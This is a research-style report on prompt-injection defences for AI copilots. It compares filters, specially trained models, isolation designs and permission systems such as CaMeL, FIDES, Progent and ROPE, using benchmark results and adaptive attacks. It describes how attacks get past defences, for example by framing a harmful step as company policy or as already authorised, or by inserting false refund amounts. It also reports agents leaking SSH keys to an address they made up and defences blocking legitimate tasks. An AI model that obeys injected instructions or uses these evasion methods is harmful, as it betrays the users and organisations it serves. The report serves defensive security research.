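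This approach works because the employee's request specifies the possible action in advance. It does not work when the employee asks the copilot to do whatever a colleague's email says, which is the example Shi and colleagues use to introduce Progent. The instructions are in the email, so the copilot can't know which tools it needs until it has read it. Progent allows the task to continue by requesting approval when the email calls for new permissions. The approver then has to decide whether each new action is something the colleague asked for or part of an attack.

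## Attack tests of filters and specially trained models

When a copilot has to read untrusted text before it can choose its next step, developers can try to stop it from obeying instructions in that text. They can screen the text, mark it as untrusted, or train the model to ignore such instructions. These defences are easy to add to an existing copilot, but they rely on a model to judge text correctly, so only tests can show how well they work.

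### How the defences work

In the earlier example, a supplier's invoice email contains a hidden instruction to forward a contract. An injection classifier is a second model that reads the email and estimates whether it contains an attack. If the classifier flags the email, the system withholds it or stops the task. Developers usually make such a classifier by further training a small language model on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*).

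Spotlighting leaves the email in place but marks it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that puts special markers around everything a tool returns and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the employee's request after the email so that the model reads the genuine instruction last.

Developers can train the model itself to ignore planted instructions. They generate many documents containing such instructions and reward the model for carrying on with the user's task. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two published examples.

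Other defences test whether text from outside is controlling the model. MELON runs the copilot twice, once with the employee's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the copilot tries to forward the contract both times, the instruction probably came from the email. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it.

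### AgentDojo

Many of the published results for these defences come from AgentDojo. It simulates four settings: an office suite with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each is a working program filled with invented data, which the copilot reads and changes by calling tools.

A user task is an ordinary request, such as summarising the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The office setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, or 240 pairs. The four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at over 900.

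The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email that the copilot must open to do its task. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated setting, for example to check whether a message went to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the copilot might also work on the judge.

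AgentDojo reports the attack success rate over all the pairs and measures utility in two ways:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the copilot completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.

A copilot can have a low attack success rate because it is bad at following instructions. In the first tests, in 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The success rate also depended on the setting. Against GPT-4o, 92% of attacks succeeded in the Slack workspace, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the copilot read.

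Several defences raised benign utility, presumably because they put more emphasis on the user's request. The classifier lowered it because frequent false alarms stopped legitimate tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that sandwiching would probably fail against an attacker who knew about it. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at each new defence, but many later papers ran only the attacks supplied with it.

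### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr and colleagues studied twelve published defences, then attacked each one with a method chosen to suit it. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two defend against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model, and the other ten defend against prompt injection.

The automated attacks generate candidate texts, try them on the defended system, score the results and use the best candidates to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the candidates. In another, the attacking model also learns from its scores through reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

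Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and sandwiching had previously kept the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%.

| Defence | Method | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Over 95% of attacks succeeded |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | Over 95% succeeded |
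| StruQ | Trains the model | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% succeeded |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% succeeded against each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% succeeded |
| MELON | Runs the task twice | 76% succeeded, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Asks for a secret word | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

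The defences were tested in different ways, so the table does not rank them. Shi and colleagues measured a 4.8% attack success rate for a model in the same family as Meta SecAlign, using a standard set of attacks. A determined search for attacks reached a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign, which makes the 4.8% figure less reassuring.

Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless. Some presented the harmful step as company policy, or as something the copilot had to do before completing the user's request. Genuine office email contains many such sentences, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. The attack text that got past MELON made an exception for summaries, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

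These percentages do not predict how often real attacks would work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power and, in the tests of classifiers, the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An outside attacker who emails a company gets much less information. But the competitors also had limited information and still found successful attacks in every case tested. As a group, they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. An organisation therefore shouldn't rely on keeping its defences secret to stop attacks.

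Jia and colleagues, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, found the same weakness. Their adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against StruQ on one benchmark. Against SecAlign, an earlier relative of Meta SecAlign, the attacks succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another. Even 46% is far too high for a mailbox, though it shows that adaptive attacks don't always come close to 100%.

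### Why fixed tests were misleading

A fixed test set contains attacks that are older than the defence, and developers often train their defences on similar ones, so a good score may mean only that the defence recognises a familiar style. Attention Tracker, a detector that Narisetty and colleagues discuss, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of the attacks on a different benchmark, and all of them once the attacker added separator characters.

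A fixed test set also measures average performance, but attackers look for the cases a defence gets wrong. An average is a reasonable way to judge a translation program because its users don't go looking for its mistakes. Some developers had also used automated searches, but these were usually generic methods with small computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence is robust; a good evaluation can only show that a strong attempt to break it failed.

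They still consider classifiers useful as one layer of defense, because classifiers are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. Microsoft uses Prompt Shields this way in its layered design, although researchers have bypassed Microsoft's injection classifier in a released copilot.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how repeated attempts affect the success rate, using a benchmark built from attacks that had worked against several models in a public competition. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. For some competing models, it reached 92%.

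If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent. The most likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over very different situations. Suppose attacks worked 10% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The attacker would then succeed 5% of the time with one attempt, 33% with ten and 50% with a hundred, roughly as Gray Swan found.

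An organisation therefore can't calculate its risk by compounding the single-attempt figure. A persistent attacker will probably succeed quite soon if the copilot does the kind of task that attackers can exploit, but may achieve nothing in a hundred attempts if it doesn't. The averages don't show which kind of task a given copilot does, so an organisation would have to test its own copilot.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on how it tested the model, describes a separate test on coding tasks using Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. With extended thinking on, 0.3% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within 200 would have been about 45%. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% figures to this coding test, apparently by mistake.

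### Results from 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company stopped using Gray Swan's older benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish them. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they worked on several models. Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, so safeguards don't seem to have tilted the comparison in its favour. However, the attacks were not written for any of these models, so the test measures resistance to known attacks.

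Anthropic also ran Shade against Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking on, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, which is the relevant figure for an attacker with one chance. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect each tool result for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, the figures fell to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers can't usually practise on their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

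The largest improvement came from auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that evaluates each action before it takes effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the tool results or the model's explanations. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't reach the classifier directly. If the copilot tries to send a password file to an unknown website, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for that.

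In a browser test with 129 scenarios, professional testers attacked models running in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The results with extended thinking on were:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Scenarios breached without safeguards | Scenarios breached with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |
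| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |

The same test shows that a newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer by itself. Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 until Anthropic switched on the safeguards.

Auto mode's classifier does not catch every attack on its own. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested it with a different set of attacks. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

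The combination works well because an attack has to get past the model and then the classifier. If the model failed on 3.7% of attacks and the classifier independently missed 7%, about one attack in 400 would get through. But they may not fail independently, because a harmful action disguised as a normal part of the task could get past both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, although they did not test auto mode.

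Other companies' products are hard to compare. VentureBeat surveyed what the large developers had published by mid-2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on GPT-5.5's connectors, which link the model to other services, while Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

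### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of an outside test of these safeguards. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to compare coding agents in July 2026, wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment.

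In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against Claude Fable 5 succeeded, nor did any against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With the comparable Auto-review setting in OpenAI's Codex, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded.

The test provides little evidence of how well auto mode blocks attacks. With the safeguards off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review blocked far more attacks because Sol was more vulnerable without it.

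Even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be above zero. If all the attempts were independent, the result would rule out a rate above about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages could expect about four to work. But ten runs of one scenario are nearly the same test repeated. If each scenario counts only once, there are 72 observations, and the result rules out only rates above about 4%.

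Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't come from the kind of adaptive test that Nasr and colleagues call for. The comparison with OpenAI may also be out of date, since OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

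Applying the result to an office copilot also assumes that it holds for other kinds of tools. Claude Code and Codex are programming tools, and Trajectory Labs connected them to a browser through its own software. A copilot that answers email handles different data, and an outside instruction can look much more like ordinary work. Anthropic describes its published data as specific to Claude Code, but on 22 October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams the following week.

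A public challenge came closer to office email. Willison reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant's instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. Trajectory Labs made only 720 attempts against each model in auto mode, but the challenge tested just one assistant with one set of rules. Opus 4.8, a later model, failed nearly a third of the time against professional testers in a browser with its safeguards off, so the challenge's result may depend as much on who was attacking and how as on the model's strength.

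## Attack tests of isolation and enforced permissions

Isolation and enforced permissions are meant to limit the damage when an attack manipulates the model. In tests, most of these designs stop nearly all attacks, but how much legitimate work the copilot still completes varies greatly with the tasks.

### Results from the designers

CaMeL, which writes its plan as code before reading anything untrusted, has one of the best-known results. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of its designers' figures, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it aims to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a company that pays by the token would spend nearly three times as much on each request. Completing seven percentage points fewer tasks seems a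 modest loss for that level of security, although CaMeL has done much worse on other tasks.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, which labels data and checks the labels before each action. They ran it with GPT-4o against the AgentDojo attack that worked best on that model, in which the attacker knows what tools the copilot has. An ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES still hid untrusted text from the planner, which cut the number to 21, about the same as a much simpler method that asks the model to discard unneeded tools at the start. With the checks on, FIDES never carried out the attacker's goal.

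That zero depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspecting the runs. They excluded cases where the policy had blocked the action the scorer counted, where the policy permitted the action, or where the attack only changed some text. This is a fair way to test whether the policy holds, but an organisation might still object to some outcomes that the policy allows.

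Costa and colleagues' main utility result is that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks. In a simple average over AgentDojo's four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES therefore recovers some of the utility lost to strict checks, but still completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

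Completion fell less in the office setting (from 75% to 59%) than in Slack (from 93% to 48%), where far more of the tasks are data-dependent. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is supposed to refuse. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of the variables that held the hidden text. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so better models should reduce this second kind of failure.

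One of FIDES's successes also shows a reliability risk. A user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent had access to the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden as untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo scored the task as complete and the agent broke no policy, but it made the decision without some of the evidence.

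Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules, had the best combination of results. In tests by Shi and colleagues with GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% succeeded with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Utility stayed about the same on both. They also simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider permissions. When a person instead reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few to consider.

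Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which compares Progent with a rival system, reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo when Progent used hand-written rules. Under attack, Progent still completed 88.5% of the office tasks and 59.7% of the banking tasks. A company could write such rules for a few standard procedures, but hardly for everything employees might ask a copilot to do.

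### An outside test of Progent

All these results came from fixed sets of attacks, and such sets had made many filters look much stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an attack designed for it. They work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principles as Progent, and their results have not been peer-reviewed.

One test of Progent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. The researchers paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with every available attack and ran the whole test three times. On average, 25.8% of the standard attacks succeeded without Progent and 4.2% succeeded with it.

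Their adaptive attack targeted the one part of Progent that a language model controls. The planted text presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues had found similar success rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, when they attacked the same part of their own system using GPT-4o.

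Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions, which would have outweighed any gain in fooling the rule-writer. The 2.6% could therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

The office setting, which is the closest to a workplace copilot, differed from the averages. No attacks succeeded there even without Progent, because the small model tended to answer the user's question and ignore the planted instruction. Progent therefore prevented no attacks in this setting, but it reduced the share of office tasks completed under attack from 56.3% to 28.5%. Across all three settings, completion fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues saw almost no loss of utility with GPT-4o, so a weak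 rule-writing model may explain much of the drop in completion.

Narisetty and colleagues call their result a small data point because it covers one defence, one weak model and one style of attack. They also set out what a more convincing test would involve. The attacker would know the defence's policy and use an automated search to improve the attack text against the running system. Researchers would try several routes:

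- forging the information that the system uses to decide where data came from
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- extracting data through side channels
- causing harm using only actions that the policy already permits

Follow-up studies would repeat the test with several defences and stronger models, and report how often each system asked the user for approval. The frequency of approval requests matters because a defence can keep its attack success rate low by passing every difficult decision to the user.

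### Tasks that change along the way

Fixed plans and permissions are a poor fit for tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as following John's emailed instructions for updating a code repository. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark built around such tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that *AgentDyn* re-evaluated Progent and CaMeL and found that they had trouble assigning suitable policies and blocked too much legitimate work. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran its own tests on AgentDyn's 60 user tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and no attacker, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of the tasks, Progent completed 6.7% (about four tasks), and CaMeL completed none.

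Ma and colleagues had an interest in these results, because they were comparing older systems with their own and three of them had helped to create AgentDyn. Progent also completes more tasks when it can gain wider permissions during a task, so a more permissive configuration might have done better. But CaMeL's drop from 77% on AgentDojo to zero on AgentDyn is far too large for such choices alone to explain. CaMeL has to make a plan before it reads anything, and many AgentDyn tasks don't allow that.

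Isolation can also cause a leak without any attacker. Ma and colleagues tested PFI, a design that replaces untrusted text with placeholders before the planner sees it. A user asked the agent to send some SSH keys, which control access to servers and code, to Alice Miller, and said her address was in the inbox. PFI had hidden the address, so the agent made one up and sent the keys there.

Tasks that leave more decisions to the agent are also easier to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that repeatedly rewrites each attack to find a version that works. In its banking tasks, 66.7% of attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when the user left the choice of action open. That fell to 23.2% when the user left only some details open, and to 13.9% when the request was fully specified, such as a payment request that names the recipient and the amount.

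### Attempts to recover the lost utility

Letting a little more information out of quarantine can recover utility. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows the model that reads untrusted text to send the planner only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. FIDES permits something similar, but Costa and colleagues left it out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

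Jacob and colleagues built three agents around this idea, including one that arranges meetings by email. A quarantined model converts the other person's replies into a list of time slots, and the planner compares the slots with the user's calendar. In tests with GPT-4o, an attacker who asked for the calendar's contents got private details from an undefended agent in 63% of email threads. The protected agent revealed nothing and scheduled 91% of meetings correctly, compared with 90% for the undefended one.

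In the shopping agent, a quarantined model reads the customer reviews and scores each from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees only the median scores, so one hostile review has little influence. The attack success rate fell from 31.7% to zero, while the share of purchases that fully met the user's request stayed at about 22%.

Bug fixing was harder. The quarantined model could pass on the type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers, but not the reporter's explanation of what had gone wrong. With GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the agent fixed only 45.0% of the bugs, down from 68.3%. The method works best when everything the agent needs fits in a short form. Answering a complaint or reviewing a contract is probably closer to bug fixing than to scheduling in this respect.

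The three zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Jacob and colleagues tested each agent with only one fixed attack text. The design itself is stronger evidence, since a time slot can't contain an instruction to forward a calendar. The time slot can still be false, and they say their method doesn't prevent deception. They also found that choosing the right fields for the bug-fixing agent took considerable trial and error, and each agent built this way needs at least two models.

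ROPE takes a different approach and lets the agent read everything. It checks where certain values came from when the agent tries to use them. Suppose Lily has emailed an employee a link to a document, and the employee asks the copilot to summarise the document and send the summary back to her. ROPE works like this:

1. A language model called the router reads only the employee's request and some trusted account information. It notes that the employee has named Lily as a source.
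2. As the agent works, a labelling program records the origin of everything it reads, using evidence such as an authenticated sender address.
3. When the agent tries to send the summary, a fixed program checks that the recipient's address appears in the request or in something that really came from Lily.

An attacker can write "this is Lily" in an email but can't easily forge an authenticated address. ROPE applies this kind of check to the parts of an action most likely to cause harm, such as the recipient, payee or link. It does not restrict the order of steps, so it can handle the email from John.

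On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it. With ROPE, the attack success rate was at most 0.3% on all four models that Ma and colleagues tested.

They also ran AutoDojo's adaptive attacks on three of those models, which is closer to the test that Narisetty and colleagues had asked for. ROPE's attack success rate barely changed, but more than 12% of attacks succeeded against Progent on two of the models. In another test, which spread the malicious goal across the user's inbox, calendar and files, no attacks succeeded against ROPE on any model, while 8.7% succeeded against Progent on GPT-4o-mini and 15.1% on Qwen3-235B. Progent still stops most attacks, but its low attack success rates on AgentDojo therefore don't carry over to stronger attacks and harder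 tasks. ROPE's results need confirmation from a group that didn't design it.

ROPE's utility depends heavily on the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, even when the agent was the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. With cheaper routers, completion fell to between 20.0% and 23.3%, and attack success rose to as much as 5.8%. Allowing these routers only to tighten the default rules brought attack success back to zero, but completion fell further, to between 15.0% and 18.3%. The router runs only once per task, so paying for a strong one may well be worthwhile.

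Ma and colleagues examined all 51 standard attacks that got past ROPE in their tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker was promoting. In 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive detail entirely to a source the attacker could edit.

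ROPE also refuses some reasonable requests. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it by following the instructions in the bill. The payee's account number appeared nowhere else, so ROPE blocked the payment. It could not tell the real account number from one that an attacker had inserted. A list of approved suppliers would solve this for regular payments, but not for a new supplier.

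*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a less flexible system. An employee digitally signs a sequence of steps in advance, and the agent can take only the next step, within the signed limits. The paper reports attack success near zero on AgentDojo and several other tests. The system could suit a monthly financial report that always follows the same procedure. The paper excludes agents that explore freely, which rules out much of what employees ask of a general copilot.

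### Attacks that tamper with the task

Most of these tests use attacks that give the agent a new goal, such as forwarding a file. The falsified invoice total is different because the agent performs the requested action, but with a wrong value. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this second kind of attack, built at Amazon.

In one case, a marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false claim, for example that company policy adds a repair allowance, which would raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so the tool call looks normal even though the amount is wrong.

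The benchmark has 90 cases set in a company's internal workspace, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. The attacker always has a legitimate role, such as supplier or buyer, and can edit only material that role normally controls. Without a defence, 17.0% of attacks succeeded on average across five models. With Progent, 15.4% succeeded, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 95.3% to 74.9%.

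Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at a sample of runs with two of the models. Progent blocked eight of the 116 harmful actions that the agents attempted. Its rules allowed the rest because each action used a tool that the task needed, and the correct amount or recipient wasn't in the user's request.

CaMeL reduced attack success to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies themselves and required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. With a looser policy, CaMeL might have completed more tasks, but it would also have relied on more of the text that attackers can edit. This and the AgentDyn result suggest that CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo is a poor guide to how it would perform on ordinary office work.

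A filter in DRIFT, another defence for agents, gave the best balance between security and task completion. It uses a language model to find and remove text that conflicts with the user's request. With only this filter running, attack success fell to 6.6%, and agents completed 98.0% of tasks when there was no attack. Against this filter, attacks that directly told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for those that misstated a fact about the current situation.

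This result shows that permission rules and filters miss different attacks, which is a good reason to use both. It does not show that filters are safer in general, because Zhang and colleagues did not test DRIFT's filter against attacks written specifically to evade it. They rewrote some attacks, but to evade a different detector.

Each case also includes a trusted record that settles the disputed point, and the user tells the agent to rely on it. In office requests, users often don't say which source to rely on. Without that instruction, an agent would have less reason to reject a false claim, and neither Progent nor ROPE would necessarily give it a reason.

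### Comparing the results

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the agent without the defence, and the second is for the agent with it. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so only figures from the same test are directly comparable.

| Design | Test and model | Measured by | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | Its designers, according to Narisetty and colleagues | None with CaMeL | 84% → 77% |
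| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | Narisetty and colleagues | 25.8% → 4.2%, or 2.6% with an adaptive attack | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack |
| Restricted data types | Calendar, GPT-4o | Jacob and colleagues | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
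| Restricted data types | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Jacob and colleagues | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | Over 12% with an adaptive attack | 46.7% → 6.7% |
| Progent | Task tampering, five models | Zhang and colleagues | 17.0% → 15.4% | 95.3% → 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Task tampering, five models | Zhang and colleagues | 17.0% → 1.3% | 95.3% → 13.3% |

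These designs greatly reduce known attacks that try to make an agent take a new action. The few adaptive tests are also encouraging, especially compared with the filters that failed more than 90% of the time. But none of these tests used the full range of methods that Narisetty and colleagues describe, and the table has no adaptive results for CaMeL or FIDES.

Most of the models are also old. Newer ones resist the standard attacks much better on their own, so a defence adds less. In the AutoDojo tests, fewer than 10% of standard attacks succeeded against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of two 2026 models on banking tasks, with 20 pairs of tasks and attacks for each condition. No attack succeeded, even without a defence. A strict list of permitted actions reduced utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. However,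 the agents attempted seven actions that the attacker wanted, and the permission check blocked them. For an organisation using a current model, enforced permissions may help mainly by preventing rare failures that small tests seldom catch, while employees notice blocked legitimate payments immediately.

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs and concluded that protection for private data is weaker than protection against unauthorised actions. Progent's AgentDojo setup allowed the agent to use all the ordinary read-only tools, so its protection depended on the rules for sending. ROPE never blocks reading and doesn't inspect the body of a message. Either system could stop an email to a stranger, but neither would reliably detect a confidential paragraph in an email to an approved supplier. FIDES can check whether a recipient is allowed to see the information if somebody has labelled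 it correctly.

These tests used simulated workplaces, with invented mailboxes and a few dozen tasks in each setting, and none ran on a commercial office copilot. However, Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and the attack success rate stayed at around 1%. Adding a check like Progent to an existing agent is therefore practical.

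Researchers at Microsoft, one of the large copilot vendors, built FIDES and published the code with a tutorial, and the company recommends information-flow control to developers. This does not show what runs inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and these studies do not establish whether any major copilot enforces such rules today. A buyer would need the vendor to specify which of the copilot's actions a fixed program checks and to provide attack and utility results for that product.

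## Experiments on human confirmation

Several of the designs above, including CaMeL and Progent, can leave their hardest decisions to a person. This assumes that the person can tell a harmful request from a routine one. Several experiments from 2026 tested that assumption, with mostly discouraging results.

### What a confirmation has to achieve

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if it shows the action the copilot will actually take. The user also has to understand what the action will do, and still be paying attention after approving many harmless requests.

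A confirmation prompt can be accurate and still mislead the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier to see the problem.

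Technical prompts can be even less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python program called setup.py. The request looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the file contains.

Sometimes people can judge what an agent is doing only from what it tells them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. IT specialists were often easier to deceive than other participants because their technical knowledge led them to trust the agent's process over the content it produced. The experiment measured whether people noticed an attack rather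 than whether they would refuse a specific request, but people can't refuse an action that the agent conceals from them.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest experiment on approval prompts is Anthropic's, published in August 2026 when the company announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic based its case for letting a classifier replace most approval prompts partly on this experiment and the Trajectory Labs attack tests.

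A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because the replacement changed only what the tester saw.

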